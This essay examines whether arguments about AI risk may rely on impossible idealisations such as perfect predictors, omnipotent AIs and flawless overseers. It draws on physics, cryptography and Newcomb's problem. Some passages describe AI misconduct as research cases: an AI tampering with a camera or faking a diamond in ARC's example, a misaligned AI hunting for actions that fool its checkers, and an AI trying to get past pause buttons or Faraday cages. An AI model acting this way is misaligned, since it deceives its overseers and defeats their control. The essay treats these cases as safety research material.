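Some tasks can be done perfectly with little computation. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. A player can write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 matches give 011, 101 and 110, so each column has two ones and the player about to move loses. Shannon mentions that somebody had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. Calling a system "perfect" in an argument is therefore not enough to show that it can't exist, because that depends on whether its task has a shortcut.

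### Limits on prediction

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that a superintelligence bound by the laws of physics would be unable to predict many things, however much computing power and memory it had, because of chaos. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, and a faster computer can't make up for missing information. The standard example is the weather. Simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate.

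Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error is about 1,000 times what it was at the start. This takes ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024. If better instruments make the initial error 1,000 times smaller, the forecast lasts ten days longer. If they make it a million times smaller, it lasts only 20 days longer. Each extra day requires twice the precision, and quantum mechanics limits how precise any measurement can be. A perfect forecast of next year's weather is probably impossible for anyone, however intelligent.

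They think that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely and over a long time. But they don't claim to have shown that human behaviour is like this. Individual neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions but not others, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. Even if it does, plenty of what people do would remain easy to predict. A stranger can guess that a driver will stop at a red light without knowing anything about the driver's neurons.

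Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing *superintelligence is not omniscience*, objected that a clever agent wouldn't rely on such predictions. It would look for a plan that works however the unpredictable part turns out. For example, a farmer who can't forecast rain three months ahead can still dig a reservoir. This seems right to me about plans in general, but it doesn't help an argument that needs the prediction itself, as an argument about a perfect predictor does.

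### Limits on reasoning

Even when all the information is available, working out what follows from it may take too long. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, such as 2^n. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. No known method for ordinary computers can recover two large primes from their product anywhere near as fast. Most people can check that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but few could name the prime factors of 1,591.

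This matters for idealised agents because formal theories of knowledge often assume that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them, which philosophers call *logical omniscience*. A logically omniscient person who knew the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. Aaronson says that nobody has ever come close to this. The point also applies to overseers of AI systems, though he doesn't discuss them. A logically omniscient overseer who had read an AI's code and knew all of its inputs would already know what it was going to do, while a real overseer with the same code and inputs might have no idea.

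These limits are less secure than those from physics. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, or even that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some problems are harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Kurt Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter. A computer could find any proof of up to 1,000 symbols by trying every possibility, but this would take until long after the stars had gone out. Gödel noted that it was far from obvious that there was no quicker way. As with the chess dictionary, the fact that brute force would take too long doesn't rule out a faster method.

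The division of methods into efficient and inefficient also describes how their running time grows with the size of the problem, but an AI will face problems of particular sizes. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps is formally inefficient but much faster in practice than one taking n^10000. And a machine that can't break a code may be able to persuade someone to give it the key.

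### Room above human ability

These ceilings are all far above what people can do. Heninger and Johnson accept that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" where a machine could do far better than humans. Ordinary chess engines already do. Clark (2000) quoted Lloyd's closing remark that the computers of the day were about 40 orders of magnitude slower than his ideal one-kilogram computer. Computers have improved a great deal since then, but they have closed only a small part of the gap.

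Requiring physical realisability rules out omniscient machines but still allows superhuman ones, which is what Genewein and colleagues expect. An argument that only needs an AI to out-plan a government or a company is largely unaffected by the AI's inability to forecast next year's weather. The LessWrong discussion makes the same point, that a machine can be far from omniscient and still much more capable than humans.

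Many sceptics of superintelligence don't rely on physics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They offer this partly as a prediction about the foreseeable future. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport claims that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Both claims are about what is feasible, so calculating what a kilogram of matter could do in principle gives no evidence for or against either.

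Thinking about unlimited machines, even without believing in them, may also lead people to neglect other possibilities. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalls being preoccupied with the sudden arrival of an all-powerful AI, although he would have put its probability well below 50 per cent. Other possibilities, such as slow progress or people keeping control, felt less real to him and he rarely thought about them. This is one person's account, and he says he has no basis for concluding that this preoccupation has led others to make bad decisions. He also still considers the scenario a real possibility. But if the habit is common, that would be a reason to start with machines that could exist.

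### Applying the standard

Someone who admits only physically realisable systems can argue from a machine that thinks far faster than any person, or from the best program that a given computer could run, but not from AIXI or an overseer who knows every consequence of what they know. They can accept a perfect predictor if it predicts a simple machine from a complete description, but not if it must forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Similarly, an optimiser can be perfect at Nim but not, as far as anyone knows, at running a country.

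The strictest version of the view, that we can conclude nothing about real systems from impossible ones, is hard to defend. The halting proof and Shannon's answer to Poe both reach sound conclusions by reasoning about impossible machines. Ngo's objection doesn't apply to either argument, because neither uses the impossible machine to predict how a real one will behave.

For a forecast, on the other hand, physical realisability is too weak a requirement. The laws of physics allow a chess dictionary with the mass of a mountain at 600 million degrees, but nobody should plan for one. They may also allow an AI that could take over the world, but someone who accepts this can still reasonably ask who will build it, how, and when.

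## The view that an impossible threat can be a design requirement

Engineers often ask whether a design would survive something they don't expect to happen. Yudkowsky goes further and asks whether an AI would be safe if it had powers that nothing could have. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* sets out his idea, in which an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. Its designers should be able to expect that it would still do what they intended, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If they expect it to do harm, they should treat this as a bug, even though no AI will ever be omnipotent.

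The argument is that a failure under impossible conditions can reveal a more general flaw. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make its engines explode. The engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years. The software should never blow up the rocket, so some part of it must work differently from how they thought, and the same flaw might show up in conditions nobody has checked. Similarly, if an AI would hurt people given unlimited power, its designers are relying on a guess about what it can't do.

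The test is meant to remove such guesses. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. This works only if they can react faster than the AI improves. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, suggests a program that measures its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspends itself until a programmer approves. This design should work even if the improvement takes a millisecond. Yudkowsky also prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones. An omnipotent route planner told only to minimise travel time would remove every other car from the road, whereas one that was only allowed to choose among the roads on a map would still just choose a road.

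Arbital applies the omnipotence test to the first line of defence, which is the design of the AI itself, and uses a lower standard for backup precautions. For example, designers might put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the AI tries to communicate without permission. No cage could hold an omnipotent AI, so every cage would fail the test. Under Arbital's standard, backup precautions therefore only have to work against an AI that has realistic power and obeys the laws of physics as people understand them.

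### Reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people in his field have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. Only one of the reasons in his post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* requires a real adversary. For example, if a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find a dangerous action that they miss. This is true even though such actions are rare, because the AI is looking for them.

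The dialogue from MIRI illustrates this with a program that takes a kilobyte of input, and so can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, only one input in 10^2300 is bad, and testing a billion random inputs per second would not hit one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to find one.

Training a neural network is more like the random case. It adjusts the network to get better scores, but it doesn't select networks for being dangerous. Shlegeris says that if half the networks training might find were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous networks are, not merely on whether one exists that could pass training. He admits he had confused the two cases himself a few days before writing the post.

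Another reason is that work on surprisingly bad scenarios may do the most good. Suppose the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of how far progress in safety exceeds the difficulty of the problem:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = progress − difficulty.

A little extra progress then raises p at the rate p(1 − p). The rate is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at even odds. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for worse scenarios than they expect. But Shlegeris points out that someone who expects disaster should work on scenarios that are better than they expect.

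He also mentions that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, and that many unlikely failures can add up. If there were 100 independent ways to fail, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent. These are good reasons to take improbable threats seriously, but they don't justify preparing for an impossible one, which adds nothing to the chance of failure.

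Shlegeris's remaining reason does apply to impossible threats. Cryptographers find it useful to assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this usually isn't true. A method that works under this assumption also works in every easier case. If they can't find one, they learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers out some other way.

### Worst cases that have to be possible

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, uses worst cases to look for flaws in training methods. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have taken this into account to predict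 the video correctly, so ARC wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can give the reporter correct training answers only for situations they understand. In those situations, a reporter that gives true answers matches one that gives the answers a person watching the video would believe. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, which is when people most need the truth. The training data alone can't determine which of the two reporters training will produce.

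ARC treats the search for a better method as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a case in which that training could produce a bad reporter. The breaker may assume, for example, that the AI reasons with a tidy diagram of causes and probabilities, although real neural networks are much messier. The method must not fail in any case, however unlikely, unless the case is "logically inconsistent or physically impossible". ARC is this strict because a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, without much warning.

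So ARC's standard is physical realisability, which the omnipotence test doesn't require. In *My research methodology*, for example, Christiano describes imagining an AI that predicts the world by simulating its atoms, with no explicit idea of larger things such as people. He dropped the story when he noticed that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But an AI could still use a simpler model that is just as hard for people to understand. The impossible case had pointed to a real problem, but he couldn't know that until he found a possible version.

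### Cryptography

The *one-time pad* is a cipher that withstands unlimited computing power, but cryptographers rarely use it. The sender and receiver share a secret key of random bits that is as long as the message. The sender compares each bit of the message with the bit in the same position in the key and writes 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. The receiver compares 1101 with the key in the same way and gets 1011 back.

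An eavesdropper with an unlimited computer can try all 16 four-bit keys, but this gives all 16 four-bit messages, each from exactly one key. The keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length. In symbols,

P(m | c) = P(m),

which means that a message m is exactly as probable after someone sees the coded text c as it was before. Even so, the pad is secure only against unlimited computation. An eavesdropper who knew every fact, as the AI in the omnipotence test does, would know the key.

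The disadvantage is that the two sides need a new stretch of key for everything they send, and must share it secretly beforehand. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that any cipher this secure needs keys at least as long as its messages, so a cleverer design can't remove this requirement. An online shop would have to deliver a secret key securely to each customer before the first purchase, and another whenever that key ran out.

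Public-key encryption avoids this. In the version called RSA, the receiver chooses two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N and another number e. Anyone can then encrypt a message m as

c = m^e mod N,

which is the remainder after dividing m^e by N. The receiver gets m back by calculating c^d mod N, where d is easy to work out from e, p and q. An eavesdropper who could find the prime factors of N could work out d too. An unlimited computer would do this immediately, so RSA fails a test that the one-time pad passes.

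RSA fails even against an attacker that physics allows. N is commonly 2,048 bits long. By the usual estimate, the best published method for ordinary computers would take very roughly 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33, to factor a number that size. Lloyd's ideal one-kilogram computer, at 5 × 10^50 operations per second, would finish in far less than a second. RSA protects people because no attacker has anything like that computer.

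A requirement to withstand an unlimited threat can therefore rule out designs that are good enough. If the people who built the internet had accepted only ciphers that withstand unlimited computation, shoppers and banks would have had no practical way to communicate privately. MIRI's example of good design would also fail the requirement. The dialogue recommends that a computer store passwords only as one-way hashes, scrambled versions that are easy to calculate but very hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the file can't read the passwords. But an unlimited computer could try every possible password until one gave the right hash.

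*AI safety mindset* points out that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Someone could record messages now and decrypt them once a large enough quantum computer exists, so organisations have begun to replace RSA. An assumed limit on what attackers can do is a guess about the future that can turn out to be wrong.

Cryptographers can say how much work an attacker would need, and use longer keys for a bigger margin. AI designers have no similar measure of how clever an AI must be to find a way round its restrictions. Arbital gives this uncertainty as a reason for the omnipotence test. It is a better reason than the one about the planets, but it is weaker where people can measure what they are worried about. A commenter named Paul asked whether an AI made of several parts had to be safe even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He thought this was ambitious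 and that such a large gap between the parts was unlikely to arise unnoticed. He wasn't convinced by the argument for preparing for a gap of any size when designers could say fairly precisely what size was safe. The reply was that the system should detect such a gap and shut down, but this doesn't explain why the precise estimate wouldn't be enough.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because AI designers hope to influence what the AI tries to do, whereas cryptographers can't change what an eavesdropper wants and so have to make the cipher strong enough. To meet the omnipotence test, designers have to build an AI that wouldn't become an enemy if it were omnipotent. They don't have to defeat an omnipotent enemy, which would be hopeless.

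### Could anything useful pass?

A machine that does nothing easily meets a requirement to be safe against an impossible threat, but it is hard to find a useful machine that also meets it. One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, who had written a PhD thesis about worst-case assumptions, expected most such assumptions to make the problem "entirely impossible". In machine learning, no method can predict well in every possible environment, because an environment could do the opposite of whatever the method predicts.

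Another commenter replied that this depends on what one asks for. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but one can guarantee low *regret*, which means doing nearly as well as the best of some set of alternatives. Suppose ten forecasters say each day whether it will rain. A standard method picks one at random each day to follow, gradually favouring those who have made fewer mistakes. Over 1,000 days, it makes on average at most about 34 more mistakes than the best forecaster, even if an enemy chooses the weather. It still predicts badly if all ten forecasters do. The commenter thought it might be similarly reasonable to ask that a robot not deliberately murder its owner, but that nobody yet knew whether this was feasible.

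The omnipotence test is also easier to pass than it sounds. The AI passes if it notices that something strange has happened and stops, so it doesn't have to use unlimited power well, or at all. But a person must then approve what it does next, and undecidability results rule out a general method for checking what any program will do. An AI that keeps stopping is also less useful, so a company may prefer one that doesn't.

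Christiano's own requirement is weaker, but he still guessed that there was only a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method for which nobody could describe a plausible failure. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for training an honest reporter. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, but it was still working on the problem afterwards.

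### What follows from a failed test

A design can fail the omnipotence test and still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. Most people wouldn't want their doctor to have unlimited power, but they still let her operate. According to MIRI's dialogue, an AI that would hurt people if it gained "total cosmic powers" is in some sense already trying to hurt them. That is true of an AI that is still searching for a way past its restrictions, but it isn't obviously true of a route planner that has never evaluated plans for removing the other cars.

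Defenders can reply that the test gives a reason to change the design and was never meant to estimate a probability. The strength of that reason depends on the cost of the change and what is at stake. *AI safety mindset* accepts that the developers of a word processor could leave an exotic bug until a customer complained. In a discussion of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a commenter who had worked in fraud prevention similarly said that large companies lose some money to fraud every year and may be right not to buy the elaborate defences that security experts would like. A company can survive those losses and learn from them, but nobody could learn from an AI that killed everyone. Yudkowsky's strictness therefore makes most sense for systems that could do irreversible harm, and when a safer design is affordable.

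A cipher that withstands an unlimited attacker also withstands every weaker one, because the unlimited attacker could do whatever the weaker one does. But an AI that would be safe with unlimited abilities may be unsafe with limited ones. A self-driving car designed to avoid accidents would be perfectly safe if it had complete information and could bring about any outcome, but with an ordinary camera it might still hit a cyclist in the fog.

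Someone who accepts this view may therefore reject a design because it would fail against an impossible threat, without claiming that the threat is coming. The failure doesn't show that disaster is likely, and passing wouldn't show that a less powerful version is safe. The defence also can't rely on impossible things, because nobody could use a design that is safe only if a perfect overseer approves each new action.

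## The view that the conclusion must survive approximation

On the fourth view, an author may assume something impossible, provided that the conclusion also holds, or nearly holds, in real cases close to the imagined one. For example, a design may be safe with an overseer who never misjudges, but no company can hire such an overseer. It might find a very good one, so someone still has to ask whether the design is nearly as safe when the overseer occasionally misjudges.

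The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that conclusions in physics must survive approximation, as Fletcher recounts in *The Principle of Stability* (2020). If a thermometer is accurate only to 0.2°C, a reading of 10°C fits a true temperature of 9.99°C or 10.01°C just as well. A theorem about what happens at exactly 10°C is therefore no use to a physicist until somebody shows that nearly the same thing happens at nearly 10°C. Fletcher generalises this into a rule that people can infer that the world has some property of a model only if all sufficiently similar models have it too.

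The rule restricts only what people can infer, not what can happen. Duhem's example was a particle sliding without friction over a surface like a bull's head, with horns and ears that stretch to infinity. Some paths stay in a limited area for ever and others go off along a horn. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard had proved that an arbitrarily small change in the starting conditions can turn one kind of path into the other. The particle must follow one kind or the other, but a physicist could not work out which from any measurement.

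What this view requires depends on what "similar" means. Suppose two stones fall side by side with the same acceleration, but one starts a millimetre per second faster. They are 3.6 metres apart after an hour, and if they fall for long enough they will be any distance apart. Matching the starting speeds more closely can make the paths as similar as we like over the next hour, but not over all future time. In the same way, an overseer who misjudges one action in a million is close to perfect if the actions come up at random, but may not be if an AI is searching for the ones that fool the overseer.

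### Norton's three shapes

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of simplifying. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the real system. An *idealisation*, in his sense, is a second system, real or imaginary, that stands in for the first. Suppose a stone falls from rest through air that barely slows it. At first, its speed after t seconds is close to gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This formula is an approximation when used to describe the real stone. It is also exactly true of an imaginary stone falling in a vacuum, and anyone who reasons about that stone instead is using an idealisation.

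We can turn an idealisation into an approximation by keeping the formula and discarding the imaginary system it describes. The reverse doesn't always work. A colony of bacteria grows roughly exponentially, and the formula fits better as the colony gets bigger, because bacteria come in whole numbers and rounding matters less in a larger colony. But an infinite colony wouldn't fit the formula perfectly, because the formula would reduce to infinity equals infinity.

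Norton, a philosopher of physics, uses *limit property* for the value that a property approaches along a sequence of systems, and *limit system* for the system at the end of the sequence, if there is one. He compares the ratio of surface area to volume in three solid shapes to show how the limit property can fail to be a property of the limit system.

The first is a capsule, which is a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with half a sphere on each end. Its area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so the ratio is

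(2a + 4) / (a + 4/3).

This ratio is about 2.57 when a is 1, 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it tends to 2 as a grows. An infinitely long capsule is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is also 2. The limit property matches the ratio of the limit system, so the infinite cylinder is a good stand-in for a long capsule.

A growing sphere has no limit system. A sphere of radius r has area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so its ratio of area to volume is 3/r, which tends to 0 as r grows. But there is no infinite sphere, because a sphere consists of all the points at a certain distance from its centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another. Zero is still a good approximation to the ratio for a huge sphere, although no sphere has a ratio of exactly zero.

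Finally, Norton stretches a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into an ellipsoid whose ends are a distance a from its centre. For large a, the area is close to π²a and the volume is 4πa/3, so the ratio of area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The middle of the ellipsoid looks more and more like a cylinder, and the limit system is the same infinite cylinder as before, with a ratio of 2. An estimate based on the cylinder would therefore be about 15 per cent too low for a very long ellipsoid. Stretching the ellipsoid further wouldn't remove the error, because it tapers along its whole length however long it gets.

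### The approximation test

Norton was writing about physics and didn't propose a procedure for judging arguments about AI. The following steps adapt his distinction for that purpose.

1. Name the quantity that the author takes to its extreme, such as a predictor's error rate or an agent's computing power.
2. State the conclusion as a function of that quantity.
3. Work out what value the function approaches as the quantity approaches its extreme.
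4. Check whether the ideal system exists, at least as a consistent description, and whether the function has the same value there.

If the limit agrees with the ideal system's value, the ideal system is a convenient shortcut. If they disagree, or no ideal system exists, the limit may still describe real cases well, but the ideal system can't be used as evidence about them.

The second step matters because one stipulation can support several conclusions. Suppose again that the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, so that an initial error of ε becomes 2^t × ε after t days. The error after ten days is 1,024ε, which approaches the perfect forecaster's error of zero as ε approaches zero. So the claim that a good enough forecaster could predict the weather ten days ahead survives approximation. The claim that such a forecaster could predict the weather on every future day does not, because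 it is true only if the initial error is exactly zero.

We also can't infer from a limit how soon a real system gets close to it. The capsule's ratio comes within 1 per cent of 2 only when the cylinder is about 65 times as long as its radius. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, points out that many models become unrealistic long before they reach their limit. With enough molecules, for example, a modelled gas would be so big that gravity, which the model leaves out, would change its behaviour. He therefore looks for behaviour that already appears at much smaller sizes.

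An argument about AI needs the same check. A proof that a conclusion holds in the limit doesn't help a forecast if the conclusion holds only for computers larger than physics allows. For Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the question is how much optimisation is enough for disaster. For Newcomb's problem, it is how accurate the predictor has to be, and for an off switch, it is how often the overseer can be wrong.

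### Two extremes at once

The test gets harder when an author idealises two things together. Consider the formula

x / (x + y),

where x and y are both positive and both shrink to zero. If x goes to zero first, the formula gives 0/y, which is 0 for every y, so the answer is 0. If y goes to zero first, it gives x/x, so the answer is 1. If they shrink together and stay equal, the answer is ½, and if y is always three times x, it is ¼. At the extreme itself the formula gives 0/0, which has no value. Asking what happens "in the ideal case" is pointless here until someone says how the two quantities approach it.

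A standard idea in thermodynamics has this problem. Norton (2012), in *Infinite Idealizations*, imagines 100 units of heat passing from a body at temperature 10 to one at temperature 9. The transfer takes one unit of time and creates 1.11 units of entropy, a measure of how much of the heat's ability to do useful work is lost. If the colder body is at 9.99 instead, the transfer takes 100 units of time but creates only 0.01 units of entropy. As the temperature difference goes to zero and the time to infinity, the amount of heat stays at 100 and the entropy created goes to zero. Textbooks call the result a "reversible" transfer.

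But no heat passes between two bodies at the same temperature, however long they are together. Nothing could have all the limiting values at once, so the idea of a reversible transfer is contradictory. Norton resolves this by treating the values as an approximation to very slow transfers, which they describe almost exactly. Giovanni Valente, as Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues report in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, instead treats the reversible process as a mathematical curve, which a real process can follow closely by making many tiny departures from equilibrium.

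Physicists who study large numbers of particles also have to choose an order when they take both the size of a system and the time to infinity. Some systems can settle into either of two states, and take exponentially longer to cross between them as they grow. Any such system of finite size will cross eventually, so it visits both states if time goes to infinity first. If size goes to infinity first, it never leaves the state it started in.

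*A framework towards understanding mesoscopic phenomena* (2013) associates thermodynamics with taking the time limit before the size limit, while *Irreversibility, equilibrium and measurement in quantum mechanics* (2026) argues that taking the size limit first is physically correct for the evolution of a large system. But *Generalized microcanonical and Gibbs ensembles in classical and quantum integrable dynamics* (2015) argues that the order typically makes no difference in the systems it studies. So it is worth checking whether the order matters before assuming that there is a problem.

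Someone who combines a perfect overseer with an unbounded optimiser takes both the overseer's accuracy and the AI's ability to find its mistakes to their extremes. In practice the overseer would make a few mistakes and the AI would be good, but not perfect, at finding them. What happens then depends on whether the mistakes become rare faster than the AI gets better at finding them, so it isn't enough to know that both are nearly ideal.

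### Whether scientists can remove their idealisations

Some philosophers think this approach is too demanding. Checking an idealisation apparently requires removing it and seeing whether the result still holds, a process philosophers call *de-idealisation*. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) collects the main objections. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argue that scientists often start with a simple model and add to it, so they have no complete description to go back to. Angela Potochnik says that scientists often don't try to remove their idealisations, because greater accuracy isn't their goal. Collin Rice argues that the false assumptions in a model can be so entangled that nobody can remove them one at a time.

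Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a complete description of anything, but they think the critics have set the standard too high. To justify a model, they say, it is enough to show that the model is close to something more realistic, which may be idealised in other ways. How close it has to be depends on its purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions.

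One way to show closeness is to vary a number within a model. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, where R is a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation drops both assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the room they take up. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law again. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, each correction is well under 1 per cent, which is why the ideal law works so well there. The new equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, so it isn't a complete description either.

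We could use AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded computation, to check whether a conclusion depends on unlimited computation, but not whether it depends on the agent being separate from its environment.

When there is no suitable number to vary, people can compare different kinds of model. The first mathematical descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities inside them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities, defined somewhat differently, occur under much more general conditions. An argument about optimal agents would similarly be stronger if its conclusion also followed from a model of agents that learn habits and make mistakes.

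The remaining method is to improve the model repeatedly and see whether its predictions get closer to measurements. Newton's theory of gravity at first seemed to account for only half of the slow turning of the Moon's orbit. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation a step further, and the discrepancy went away. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but some discrepancies persisted through many improvements, and physicists abandoned it.

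This last method helps least with the most serious AI risks. Researchers can check a prediction about today's systems against how those systems behave, and then correct the model. They can't repeatedly test predictions of human extinction this way. For these risks they have to rely more on the first two methods, or on measuring less serious behaviour that they think has the same cause.

### Boiling water and infinite systems

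The philosopher Robert Batterman objects more fundamentally that science sometimes needs an infinite idealisation that it can't replace with approximation. His main example is phase transitions, such as water boiling. Physicists represent a phase transition as a singularity, a point where some quantity jumps or its graph has a sharp corner. But their equations for any finite number of molecules give smooth graphs. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that phase transitions require an infinite system, although a kettle contains only finitely many molecules.

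Batterman, in 2005 work quoted in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021), accepts that real systems are finite but argues that we need infinite ones to understand them. He says the idea of approximating a singularity "fails to make sense" because behaviour at the limit differs in kind from behaviour on the way there. If he is right, the approximation test would reject some of the best explanations in physics.

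Norton replies with a simple function that has the same feature:

f(x) = (x/L)^(2n).

The function's graph is smooth for every finite n. As n grows, the function tends to 0 when x is between −L and L and to infinity outside that range, so the limit has a jump at each edge. If L is 1 and n is 100, the function is less than a billionth at x = 0.9 and about 190 million at x = 1.1. Anyone who drew this would draw a vertical wall, and could get it from the finite cases without supposing that anything has an infinite n.

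Norton thinks boiling is like this. The properties of real water change so quickly that nobody could tell the change from a jump. If someone showed that the change was truly instantaneous, they would have refuted the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules. Norton quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who says that experiments on small samples do show the sharp corner becoming rounded.

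Actual infinite systems can also behave in ways that no finite system does. In Norton's example, an infinite row of weights joined by springs can be perfectly still and then spontaneously start moving, violating conservation of energy. The motion comes in from ever more distant weights, and there is no last weight where it would have to begin. Physicists rule this out by adding conditions that make the infinite system behave like a finite one. Norton takes this as evidence that the finite systems determine how the infinite one should be treated.

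Butterfield largely agrees. He accepts that physicists need the limit to deduce a perfectly sharp transition, but holds that a weaker version of the same behaviour occurs in finite systems and that only this version is physically real. He also quotes a later passage in which Batterman admits to having spoken "rather sloppily" of genuine physical singularities.

*Irreversibility, equilibrium and measurement in quantum mechanics* still maintains that only the infinite limit can capture how large systems differ from small ones. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) also considers infinite systems necessary for some purposes, but stresses that the idealised case stays extremely close to the real one, which is all the approximation test requires. Even if nobody could understand boiling without imagining infinitely many molecules, it wouldn't follow that the water in a kettle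 has properties that only an infinite amount of water could have.

### What the standard permits and forbids

In one way this view is more permissive than the view that a coherent idealisation is enough. The idea of a reversible transfer of heat is contradictory, yet engineers can use its limiting values because slow transfers come very close to them. Similarly, an author may assume a predictor that can't exist, or even one whose description is incoherent, if the conclusion is about very good predictors.

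The author can't rely on a property that only the ideal case has. If an agent would behave in some way only when it was exactly optimal, or a design would be safe only if its overseer never made a mistake, we can't infer anything from the conclusion about systems that people could build. The conclusion might still be true of real systems for some other reason, but the author would need a separate argument for it. Even a conclusion that survives approximation isn't enough for a forecast, because people might never build a system close enough to the ideal.

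Some arguments, such as the halting proof and the use of AIXI as a counterexample, don't have to pass the test, because they don't depend on real systems being similar to the ideal one.

The test does apply to Turner's spherical cow. On this view, he can start with the sphere, but he can't draw conclusions about real cows until he has worked out which differences between them matter.

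## Can a perfect predictor exist, and does perfection matter?

Philosophers usually discuss perfect prediction through Newcomb's problem. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor guessed which the player would choose. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows these rules but not what the predictor guessed.

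| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. Nozick's predictor is "almost certainly" right rather than perfect. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) recounts that Nozick found nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31 per cent favoured one.

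### How accurate the predictor has to be

*Evidential decision theory* tells the player to treat each choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the player makes. The expected winnings are then

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000.

With a perfect predictor, p is 1, and the player should expect $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from both. If p is 0.99, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. If p is 0.5005, they are equal, at $500,500 each. To find this threshold, we ask when one box does better:

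1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p)

2,000,000p > 1,001,000

p > 0.5005.

A predictor only slightly better than a coin is therefore enough, and a friend who knows the player well could probably predict that accurately. The argument for one box easily passes the approximation test. The expected advantage of taking one box is 2,000,000p − 1,001,000 dollars, which falls smoothly from $999,000 to $979,000 as p drops from 1 to 0.99. The ideal case is therefore a good stand-in for cases near it, as with Norton's capsule.

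The threshold is this low because the transparent box contains so little. If it contained $900,000, p would have to exceed 0.95. An imperfect predictor can be accurate enough as long as the transparent box contains less than $1 million.

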